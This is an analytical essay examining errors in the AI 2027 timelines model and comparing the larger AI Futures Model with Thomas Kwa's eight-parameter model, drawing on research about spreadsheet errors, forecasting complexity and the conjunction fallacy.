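Titotal found other inconsistencies in the benchmarks-and-gaps model by tracking one quantity across sections. Lifland's estimate for the difficulty of large software projects assumed that the time horizon would by then be doubling every three months. But the simulation started with a doubling time of about three months, roughly eight doublings earlier. In the superexponential runs, the doubling time should have fallen to less than half of that by the point Lifland was considering. The authors replied that this criticism might be right.

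The same model also shortened the doubling time in its exponential runs, where it should stay constant, partly to allow for superexponential growth before the simulation began. Its authors said they had used a single estimate to balance the two possibilities. They agreed that they had not done this well, but thought the effect on the result was small. Each estimate looks reasonable alone, so someone reviewing the inputs one by one would probably miss the conflict.

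### The RE-Bench curve that the simulation ignored

The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, which the authors took to be the level of the best human. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores so far and gives an 80% interval for that date, from early 2026 to early 2027. Titotal read the code and found that the simulation doesn't use this curve. The program contains no function that handles RE-Bench scores. It takes the date from an interval that each forecaster set by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

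Titotal first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up because the summary table left out the hand-set dates. The dates were in an earlier table, in the section on RE-Bench. Titotal added a correction to the critique, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood", but still held that a reader would think the curve's output went into the simulation.

The authors agreed that the text was unclear but denied that it misrepresented the code. Directly below their dates, they had explained that the curve probably overestimated progress slightly, because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new record score. They also pointed out that the two forecasters could not have given different dates if both had used the curve's output. These points answer the charge of concealment well, but they don't fully explain the numbers. If the curve overestimates progress, the adjusted dates should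 be later, yet Jurkovic's interval is earlier than the curve's. Lifland's much wider interval is easier to understand, because he thought the curve left out too much uncertainty. The authors have since added that their dates were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve.

The S-shaped curve depended heavily on a guess about its upper limit, which the forecast set at a score of about 2.0. The write-up said that changing the limit made little difference. This was true within the range tested, 1.75 to 2.25, where a change of 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. But titotal pointed out that with a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. When titotal fitted the limit to the data, the curve levelled off close to the scores AI already had. Lifland replied that such a low limit, about 0.5, cannot be right because the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0. His argument is the stronger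 one, but it also means that the data could not determine when AI would match the best human.

Lifland explained that the RE-Bench step was partly left over from a version of the model that came before METR's work on time horizons. The authors agreed that the step served little purpose, blamed time pressure, and dropped it from the next model.

Unclear text also led titotal to make a comparison that isn't quite valid. Titotal checked the benchmarks-and-gaps curves against METR's measurements and found a poor fit. But the model defined a task's length as the time a top expert would need, whereas METR used the times of the people it had hired, and the write-up had not made this difference clear. The authors guess that the two measures differ by about a factor of five. Putting both on the same scale would improve the superexponential curve's fit to recent data and worsen its fit to the years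 before 2023.

### A graph that no version of the model produced

Many readers probably know the forecast from a graph on the AI 2027 website, which shows METR's measurements and a line curving steeply upward to tasks that take people years. Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph on Twitter, and the blogger Scott Alexander, another AI 2027 author, shared them on his own site. When OpenAI released new models in April 2025, both men cited the models' position near the line as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call".

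Titotal could not reproduce the line from any version of the model. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the simulations used 10%. The line did not match the caption either. On the line, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half and the next doubling took only about a year, a drop of far more than 15%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, when METR's figure was 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest models in METR's data. The authors said those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful.

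Lifland confirmed that the line did not come from the model and said he had meant it only to give a rough sense of the model. He then plotted simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the story, and agreed that the line was not representative of them. He had planned to use a real run in the original graph but ran out of time before the deadline.

Well after titotal's critique, the authors found that the code for the line also had a bug. It made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. Doubling the logarithm squares the horizon, so only a few such steps fit between 8 seconds and several years. The line they meant to draw is much closer to the model's typical runs.

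The authors argue that the mistake understated their case. Their line was higher in 2025 than the forecasting model's central run, so a new AI model that landed on the line was further ahead of the actual forecast than it seemed. This is a fair reply about the direction of the error, but readers were still judging the forecast by a line that the forecasting model had not produced, and a disappointing AI model could just as wrongly have counted against the forecast. The authors now also say that the new results were minor evidence, and mostly about the speed of doubling rather than whether growth was superexponential.

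### Research that never gets harder

When the AI Futures Project published its replacement model in December 2025, it reported that the old one had assumed that software research does not get harder as it advances. This was one of the old model's most important faults, but the forecasters had not realised they were making the assumption, and Titotal's critique did not identify it.

A standard equation from the economics of growth, which the new model uses, shows what was missing. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* the research effort and *β* a number for how quickly new ideas become harder to find, then:

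growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^*β*

The old model in effect set *β* to zero, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. With *β* above zero, the same doubling speeds up growth at first, but the extra growth fades as the easier discoveries run out. If research effort is already growing steadily, software efficiency ends up higher than it would have been by a fixed factor of 2^(1/*β*), which is four when *β* is 0.5. The old model therefore exaggerated how much early AI help would shorten the wait for a superhuman coder.

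The people involved were familiar with diminishing returns. Davidson's 2023 model, which inspired many of the choices in AI 2027, already used an equation that included them. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast also had a parameter for them, although it used a value of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. The timelines model had no such parameter, so forecasters estimating its inputs would not have been asked about diminishing returns. Comparing the model with Davidson's equations could have revealed the omission, but varying its inputs one at a time could not have.

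### Where the five years came from

With median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's January 2027 on the superexponential curve. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New values for inputs, mostly those for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
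| Slower projected growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The breakdown fits the group's statement that better modelling moved its forecasts more than new evidence did. It attributes only 0.6 of a year, in the first row, directly to new measurements, which showed that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. The figures are rough, and because the parts of the model affect one another, each part's share may depend on the order of the changes. The total difference from the old model's exponential version is about three and a quarter years.

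Outright mistakes explain less than half of the shift. The two-year delay from weaker AI help includes the correction for diminishing returns and the interpolation bug, but it also reflects a deliberate choice. The new model assigns lower uplift to AI systems that are not yet superhuman coders. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the bug, and the rest comes from replacing the intended formula with a less optimistic one. Leaving out computing power for experiments, which Davidson's model had included, was a simplification, though a damaging one.

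The faults affected more than the published graphs, because the forecasters used the model to form their own opinions. Lifland's median date for AGI was 2035 in mid-2024, according to the AI Futures Project's record. He moved it to 2032 that December, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected, and to 2031 in April 2025. In July 2025 he moved it back to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, and in November he returned to 2035 after seeing early results from the model's replacement. Other evidence also contributed to some of these changes, including higher RE-Bench scores than he had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convinced him.

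### Who had read what

More than 100 people commented on drafts of the AI 2027 story, but their comments are little evidence of how well anyone had checked the timelines model. The authors say they sent the model's write-up to everyone who received the later drafts, and almost none of them looked at it. They put about 5% as much effort into the model as into the story.

They asked a few people to review the timelines forecast in particular, most notably the forecasters from FutureSearch. But they mainly wanted estimates of the inputs and did not specifically ask for criticism of the model's structure. The FutureSearch forecasters still formed opinions about the structure, and preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model to the time-horizon one. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.

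People who were sent a draft, even of the story, had not necessarily read all of it. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus said he had read a small piece in draft. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he was sent the full website.

The May 2025 update had even less review. Lifland changed the growth curve and added equations for research staff and accumulated research. In June he put the new version on the website without announcing it, and he later apologised for this. Kokotajlo and the rest of the team had not yet reviewed it in depth. Titotal, Lifland's most thorough critic, looked at it briefly, found that the write-up did not list or explain most of the new equations, and decided not to examine them until it did. The program also still contained the old uplift formula and its bug.

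Titotal had no special access and worked in spare time, but read the code alongside the text, wrote out the missing equations and plotted individual runs, including runs into the past. Most other reviewers would have seen only the final distribution of dates, which was so wide that a nine-month error did not stand out. Titotal also made mistakes, including the misread RE-Bench table. One of titotal's backward runs also differed from the authors' reconstruction, and they concluded that the error was probably titotal's.

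### How common such errors are

One serious bug in a program of about 300 lines is not unusual. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (Raymond Panko, 1998, updated 2008) collects audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. Close to 90% of them contained errors, and Panko concluded that even after careful development, 1% or more of formula cells are wrong. At that rate, most spreadsheets have enough formulas that at least one error is very likely, though many errors have little effect on the result.

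In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet and asked students to look for them, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. Students may do worse than professionals, but these students knew they were looking for errors, unlike most readers of the AI 2027 drafts.

Scientific software has similar problems. In *The T Experiments* (1997), the computer scientist Les Hatton used automatic tools to check a large collection of scientific programs for serious faults. He found about 8 per 1,000 lines of C and about 12 per 1,000 lines of Fortran. At those rates, a 300-line program would contain two to four. The comparison is rough, because Hatton's tools checked for misuse of the programming language that might cause a failure, and would not have detected the missing subtraction in Lifland's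 formula.

Another of Hatton's experiments is closer to the AI 2027 case. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), by Hatton and Andy Roberts, compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. Different teams had written the packages independently, in the same language and from the same published methods. Given the same data and settings, the packages produced results that diverged by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random, so averaging would not have removed them. The write-up did not clearly state Lifland's formula, but a second programmer working from a clear statement of it would have got different values from his, so this method would probably have exposed the uplift bug.

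The best-known spreadsheet error in economics involved more than a coding slip. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since 1945. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, could not reproduce the figure from public data, so he asked for the spreadsheet and received it. *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), by Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, calculated the correct average as growth of 2.2% a year. A formula had left out five of the 20 countries, but this explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of it came from missing years of data and from giving each country equal weight, so that a single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

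AI 2027 came with its code, and titotal's critique appeared within three months. Herndon and his colleagues published their critique three years after the original paper. Reinhart and Rogoff quickly admitted the spreadsheet error but continued to defend how they had weighted the countries.

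## Whether added detail makes a forecast better

The AI Futures Project addressed the omissions in its old model by building a larger one, the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published an eight-parameter model of the same process that produces similar dates. This raises the question of what the 25 extra parameters add, and whether they could make the forecast worse.

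### The price of an extra parameter

A forecaster who leaves out a real factor gets a biased forecast, which more data on the other factors won't correct. A forecaster who includes the factor has to estimate its effect, and the estimate will contain an error of its own. If *b* is the factor's true effect on the forecast date and *s* is the typical error in estimating that effect, the factor contributes the following to the forecast's expected squared error:

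if left out: *b*²

if included: *s*²

Including a factor in a forecast helps only if the typical error in estimating its effect (*s*) is smaller than the error from leaving it out (*b*). Suppose a shortage of computing power for experiments will delay a milestone by 12 months. Leaving this delay out of the model adds 144 to the squared error. Including an estimate that is typically wrong by 6 months adds only 36, but one that is typically wrong by 18 months adds 324, which makes the more complete model's forecast worse.

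The forecaster can also include only a fraction of the estimated effect. The best fraction is *b*² / (*b*² + *s*²). In the 18-month case this is 31%, and using it lowers the squared error to about 100, which is better than leaving the factor out or including it in full. So even a poorly measured factor deserves some weight. But calculating the fraction requires *b* and *s*, and for many of the factors in an AI forecast nobody knows either one.

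Extra parameters also make it harder to learn from a small amount of data, because each one gives the model another way to fit the same observations. Statisticians often allow for this with Akaike's information criterion. If *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting settings, then:

criterion = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Under the Akaike information criterion, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. But *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) points out that modellers cannot use such a rule when they have no observations to compare with the model's output. They then have no standard way to tell when to stop adding parts. AI forecasters are mostly in this position. They have measurements of time horizons, but very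 different curves can fit these about equally well, and they have no observations of AI replacing a company's coders.

### Doubt about the equations

A Monte Carlo simulation draws new inputs for each run but uses the same equations every time. The resulting spread of dates shows how uncertain the forecaster is about the inputs, assuming the equations are right. For example, the AI 2027 timelines model left out diminishing returns, and more runs would have made its distribution more precise without correcting that error.

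Puy and colleagues used an irrigation model to show how large structural uncertainty, or doubt about a model's equations, can be. To estimate how much water a wheat field needs, the model first calculates how much water a standard crop such as grass would lose to the air. Scientists have about 50 equations for this and don't agree on the best one. Two of the most popular can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. The researchers ran the model with each of these two equations, then with a switch that picked one of the two at random for each run. The switch made the model only slightly more complex, but it made the range of results much wider than with either equation alone. A modeller who had picked one equation would have reported too narrow a range and could not have discovered this from the output.

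Lifland and Jurkovic used a switch of this kind in the AI 2027 model, dividing their simulations among three types of growth curve. This was better than committing to one curve, but a switch covers only the equations the modeller has thought of, and the modeller has to judge how probable each one is. Lifland tries to account for the remaining structural uncertainty by manually moving his final forecast later, to allow for unknown faults in his model.

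### Simple methods in competition

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that measured the difference, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

| Type of forecast | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error from complex methods |
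|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combinations of forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

Green and Armstrong looked especially for studies where complexity had helped, and sent their draft to email lists asking for contrary evidence. They still call their assessment crude and do not claim that the review was comprehensive. They counted ties in favour of simplicity. They also decided for themselves which methods were simple, and the researchers who wrote one paper on neural networks disagreed with their reading of its results.

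The review counts a method as simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. One of the studies it cites supports using more variables. Andreas Graefe took all 27 variables from nine statistical models of US presidential elections and gave each the same weight. The error was 48% lower than that of the typical original model and 29% lower than that of the best one. A forecaster who uses equal weights gives up the chance to find the ideal weights but avoids the errors in estimating them. The review is therefore evidence against elaborate ways of weighting and connecting factors, but not against including many of them.

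Green and Armstrong also recommend breaking a problem into parts if there is reliable information about each part and the parts are easier to predict than the whole. They warn that multiplying the parts together can multiply the errors too. The AI Futures Model multiplies several quantities, and there is hardly any reliable information about some of them.

Some of the strongest evidence in the review comes from competitions in which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues tested many methods on the same data series. In the first, reported in 1982, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error on average than the more complex ones, over 1,001 series and up to 18 months ahead. One of the two repeated the latest value after adjusting for the season. The advantage fell to 27% in the second competition and less than 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong think it shrank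 because contestants had learned what worked and built the simple methods into more elaborate software.

The Global Treasurer's *“Simple” forecasting methods are still better* (2018) describes a later comparison in which Makridakis and colleagues tested eight machine-learning methods against eight simpler statistical ones, and the simpler group again did better. But machine learning did well in M5, the fifth competition, held in 2020 with Walmart sales data. The contestants had tens of thousands of related sales series, so a program could use one product's sales to help forecast another's. Complex methods can evidently improve forecasts when there is enough relevant data to constrain them.

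Little of this applies directly to a one-off event such as the arrival of the first superhuman coder. The M5 results don't support a complex AI forecast, because there are no earlier transitions of this kind for a model to learn from. The success of simple methods is also a poor guide, since many of them predicted little or no change over a few months, and a forecast of no change would never predict a superhuman coder. However, the reason complex methods failed does apply to AI. They had parts that the data could not determine, and AI forecasters have far less data than the contestants did. This is a good reason to ask for a justification of each added part, but it doesn't mean we should expect the AI Futures Model to be 27% less accurate than Kwa's.

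### Inputs that interact

Puy and colleagues studied a problem closer to AI forecasting, because they were interested in models whose results nobody can yet check. They asked how the range of results changes as a model becomes more detailed. They described the detail with two numbers, which they call the model's effective dimensions. One is the number of inputs that noticeably influence the result. The other is the size of the largest groups of interacting inputs needed to explain 99% of the variation.

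The uncertainty in a forecast depends heavily on how the model's inputs interact. Suppose every input is uncertain by 50% of its average value and the errors are independent. If a model adds *k* similar inputs, the uncertainty in the total is 50% divided by √*k*, because some of the errors cancel out. If it multiplies them, the uncertainty in the product is √(1.25^*k* − 1), which grows with *k*.

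| Number of inputs | Uncertainty if added | Uncertainty if multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 22% | 143% |
| 10 | 16% | 288% |

Puy and colleagues tested whether this was a general pattern by generating more than two million artificial models from 13 basic types of curve, varying the number of inputs and the interactions between them. The range of results tended to widen as they added inputs and interactions, and it still widened when they kept the number of inputs at 15 and added only interactions. There were exceptions, and some models with very different effective dimensions had equally wide ranges.

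One example from Puy and colleagues is a model of radioactive waste leaking from an underground store. Only one input matters at the start, two matter once the waste reaches the buffer around the store, five in the surrounding rock, and six by the time people and animals drink contaminated water. Uncertainty increases most between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity that leaves the buffer, which a model can predict fairly well, instead of the dose that people receive.

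AI forecasts contain a similar chain, from automated coding to automated research to superintelligence. Kokotajlo says he trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff, which comes later in the chain, than on timelines. If the waste example applies here, forecasters should put more effort into the early milestones and treat dates for superintelligence as much less certain.

A wider range does not make a forecast worse, however. Leaving a factor out of a model amounts to assuming that it is known exactly, so a small model's narrow range may understate the uncertainty. Puy and colleagues show that added detail does not usually make a forecast more precise, but they do not show that smaller models are closer to the truth. The Conversation's *How a quest for mathematical truth…* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, places the burden of proof on modellers who think that extra detail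 improves accuracy, as do Green and Armstrong.

The calculation with multiplied inputs also exaggerates the problem for dates, because dates often depend on the logarithm of an input. In the AI Futures Project's hand calculation of August 2026, a much higher target for uplift added only a few months. Errors in growth rates affect dates more, because they add up over the whole forecast period.

### How the AI Futures Model works

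The AI Futures Model is a loop in which better software leads to better AI, which then helps to improve the software. Its measure of AI capability is effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. This share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. On each task, the model adds the work of human coders to the work of AI. It then combines the tasks:

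coding labour = (average over all tasks of labour⁻²)^(−1/2)

In the formula, the tasks with the least labour matter most. Suppose AI can do half the tasks almost without limit, and all the human coders move to the other half. Each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and total coding labour rises by a factor of about 2.8. The human tasks still limit the total, but the abundant AI labour on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage.

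More coders working at once do not speed up a project in proportion. The model therefore raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so that four times as much labour counts as twice the speed. It does something similar with computing power for experiments, using a power of 0.65, so that ten times as much computing power counts as about 4.5 times as much. It then combines the two adjusted quantities, *L* for labour and *C* for computing power, to get the rate at which a company can run experiments:

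experiment throughput = [*αC*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *α* sets the relative importance of computing power, and *ρ* sets how easily labour can replace it. The median estimate of *ρ* is about −0.155, and because it is below zero, even unlimited coding labour cannot produce unlimited experiments if the company has a fixed amount of computing power. The forecasters are very unsure how high the limit is. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed.

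Research taste determines how much a company learns from its experiments. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it exceeds. The two together give the company's research effort:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

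Research effort then raises software efficiency according to the growth equation given earlier, where *β* represents diminishing returns. Better software increases effective compute, and the cycle continues.

METR's time horizon has a limited role in the model. The model uses it to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then sets the S-shaped curve so that AI can do all coding tasks at that level of compute. One of the developers said the team wanted to estimate this requirement in other ways too but ran out of time before publication.

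The individual steps are mostly reasonable, and economists often use similar formulas for combining tasks. But some steps extrapolate far beyond anything people have observed. Kwa questions whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas roughly 50 times better, as the rule for research taste implies. The forecasters have some evidence about how taste varies among human researchers, but it comes from a survey with 12 responses.

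### Kwa's version with eight parameters

Kwa had already written a summary of the AI Futures Model when he built his own. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he explains that he wanted something easier to understand and less dependent on the time horizon. He spent about 15 hours on it. The model has two main equations:

rate of change of *S* = [*L* / (1 − *f*)]^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

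*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*CS* / *H*)^*v*

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *H* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and *v* determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and computing power, and *β* again makes software harder to improve as it advances. *α* has a different meaning in the AI Futures Model.

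When AI can do a fraction *f* of tasks, people work only on the rest, so their labour on each remaining task grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f*). That factor is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 100 when it can do 99% of them.

| Part | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs | Absent |
| Growth in capability | Can be superexponential before the Automated Coder, apart from AI's help with research | No superexponential growth unless labour or computing power grows that way |
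| Skills | Coding and research taste are separate | One figure for all AI research tasks |
| Extent of automation | AI eventually does all coding | AI approaches 100% of tasks but never reaches it |
| Shortage of labour on some tasks | More work on other tasks compensates slightly | No compensation |
| Unlimited computing power with fixed labour | Limited progress | Unlimited progress |
| Takeoff after full automation | Simulated | Absent |

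Kwa keeps the central loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. He also keeps effective compute, the S-shaped automation curve and diminishing returns. Most of his changes are deliberately conservative and should make the forecast later. His treatment of labour and computing power should make it earlier, though he thinks the effect is small.

With Kwa's ranges for the inputs, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, though he gives it as mid-2032 later in the same note. In most of his simulations, research output in 2035 is between 300 and 3,000 times its present level. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

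A reader can roughly reproduce the date by hand. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. The ratio *f* / (1 − *f*) is 0.6 at the midpoint of 37.5% and 99 at 99%, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of 165. His range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2. With the middle value of 2.85, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. Software efficiency was growing by a factor of 5 a year and computing power by a factor of 2.6, so effective compute was growing by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a two-million-fold increase takes about 5.7 years, until autumn 2031.

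The simulation gives a somewhat later date because it also includes slower growth in computing power and labour after 2029, diminishing returns, and the speed-up from automation. The hand calculation still accounts for most of the answer, and it shows how much the date depends on 1/*v*. With 1/*v* at 1.5 the date is around the start of 2029, and with 4.2 it is in mid-2034. Someone who disagrees with Kwa can see that the inputs to dispute are 1/*v* and *β*, the other input he found to have a large effect. This is an advantage over a model whose results only a computer can produce.

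### A narrow range and a familiar answer

Lifland welcomed the smaller model but thought it "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa replied that his own view was definitely more uncertain than the model's output, but he did not want to widen the input ranges artificially to match it. He argued that if a model's range is narrower than its author's, the model probably leaves something out, and the author must decide whether that factor is worth adding.

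Another reader objected that Kwa seemed to treat removing a very uncertain input as an improvement in itself, when the future may simply be very uncertain. Kwa answered that researchers can measure AI's uplift directly, so a forecaster does not have to guess how it depends on the time horizon. This is a good argument for collecting the data, but he conceded that his current range for coding uplift, 1.4 to 2.5, was also an educated guess. Until better measurements exist, much of the narrowness of the forecast's range comes from the fixed equations, especially the assumption that automation will continue along one S-shaped curve. Kwa also considers this assumption the main remaining source of doubt, since later tasks may not be as easy to automate as the early ones.

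A third reader tested part of this by adding bottlenecks to Kwa's model, expecting them to be crucial, but they delayed the result by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power seemed to matter more. The spread of Kwa's simulations doesn't fully reflect either factor, because every run uses the same type of curve and the same path for computing power.

Kwa concludes from his model that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". That seems right for the parts he removed. A forecaster can drop the time horizon, and research taste as a separate factor, and still get a date in the early 2030s for something close to full automation. But the comparison doesn't test the parts he kept. If automation does not follow an S-shaped curve, or if *β* is much higher than both forecasters think, both models will be wrong in the same direction.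 He also took many of his input values from other AI timelines models and from asking around, and his path for computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

The value of a second forecast depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. Averaging two equally good forecasts reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Nobody knows how correlated these two models' errors are, but the correlation is probably high because the models have so much in common. The models also forecast different milestones, so some of their agreement may be a coincidence. Lifland's late-2030 median is for AI that can replace all of a company's coders, while Kwa's date is for automating 99% of AI research work.

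A model with a different structure would provide a better comparison. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, adds economic detail, with separate modules for AI development, the automation of work, and output, consumption and investment. Money from the wider economy pays for further AI development. Its date for AGI, 2034, is not far from the others, but Epoch AI says that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. It also warns that the program may fail to find the correct solution for some settings, and advises users who get a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the answer jumps. The extra economic detail therefore adds a source of error and does little to confirm any of the dates.

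### Every relevant factor, or only a few

When titotal complained that the AI 2027 model was too complicated, Lifland replied that forecasters should make their best guess about how each relevant factor affects the result. He agreed that more empirical support would be good, but thought that getting it at present would mean ignoring very important factors. Leaving out a factor amounts to guessing that it has no effect, which strengthens his case. The AI Futures Project's breakdown of its five-year shift also supports it, since a good part of the shift came from factors that the old model had left out.

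The same history shows that adding one relevant factor can make a forecast worse if the forecaster leaves out another that offsets it. The AI 2027 model included the speed-up from AI's help with research but not the diminishing returns that would have offset part of it. If both are left out and the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is reached in about April 2031. That date is eight months earlier than the much larger replacement model's, while the full AI 2027 model's dates were about three to five years earlier than the replacement's. So the simplest calculation came closest to the group's later view. This may be partly luck, since the replacement also uses a different threshold, and the later view could be wrong.

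The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters but still leaves out things that may matter. It does not model training data separately and assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make his dates a little later. Kwa's model has the same gap, as one of its readers pointed out.

Kwa's objection to the larger model was practical. He found the number of parameters "a bit overwhelming" and said he had to trust both whoever had estimated them and the choice of equations. He could not find all the equations in one place. After talking to two of the developers for about an hour, he felt he understood the model fairly well, but few readers will get that opportunity. Under Green and Armstrong's definition, a forecast is complex if a specialist in the field cannot follow it without help from its authors.

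One of the developers replied that some parameters matter much more than others and that the five main controls on the model's website cover the most important ones. Users can also switch off certain features. These options reduce the number of guesses a reader has to examine closely, but the reader must still trust the equations that connect them. Kwa's model also requires trust because its inputs are guesses, but a reader can consider its eight guesses one at a time.

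The right amount of detail also depends on the question. Kwa's model suggests that a few quantities mostly determine when AI takes over most AI research, and the case for including other parameters is weak until someone shows that they improve the forecast. But his model cannot estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow, because it does not represent research taste separately. In the AI Futures Model, research taste largely determines whether progress then speeds up by itself. With Lifland's inputs, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research uplift faster than the last in 38% of simulations. With every input at its median, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before.

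## How detailed stories and chains of steps distort probability

An extra part in a model may or may not improve a forecast. An extra event in a story can never make the whole story more probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen. This is the conjunction rule, and for two events A and B it follows from:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because the probability of B given A can't be more than 1. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step convincing even though the scenario as a whole is unlikely.

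### Why a fuller story seems more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, 56% still made the error. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version with rating scales, but 36% still got it wrong.

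Knowing the subject didn't help much either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, one option was partial paralysis, which is unusual in such cases, and another combined it with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of answers ranked the combination above the unusual symptom alone.

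The test closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. The effect was smaller for a question about oil, where the mean estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the forecasters thought of higher prices whether or not the question mentioned them.

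Their explanation is that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe. In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman, once convicted of smuggling, by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students thought this more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. In AI 2027, nearly every event has a plausible cause in an earlier one.

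One objection to these experiments is that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answers don't violate the rules of probability. This can't explain the Istanbul result. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

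A better objection is that the mention of Poland gave the second group useful information. Forecasters who hadn't thought of an invasion could reasonably raise their estimate once the question mentioned one. The two averages would still be inconsistent, but because the first group failed to imagine how a suspension might come about. Similarly, someone who reads AI 2027 may reasonably come to think superhuman AI more likely if they learned of a route from it that they had overlooked. They would still be wrong to think the story itself more probable than superhuman AI arriving at all.

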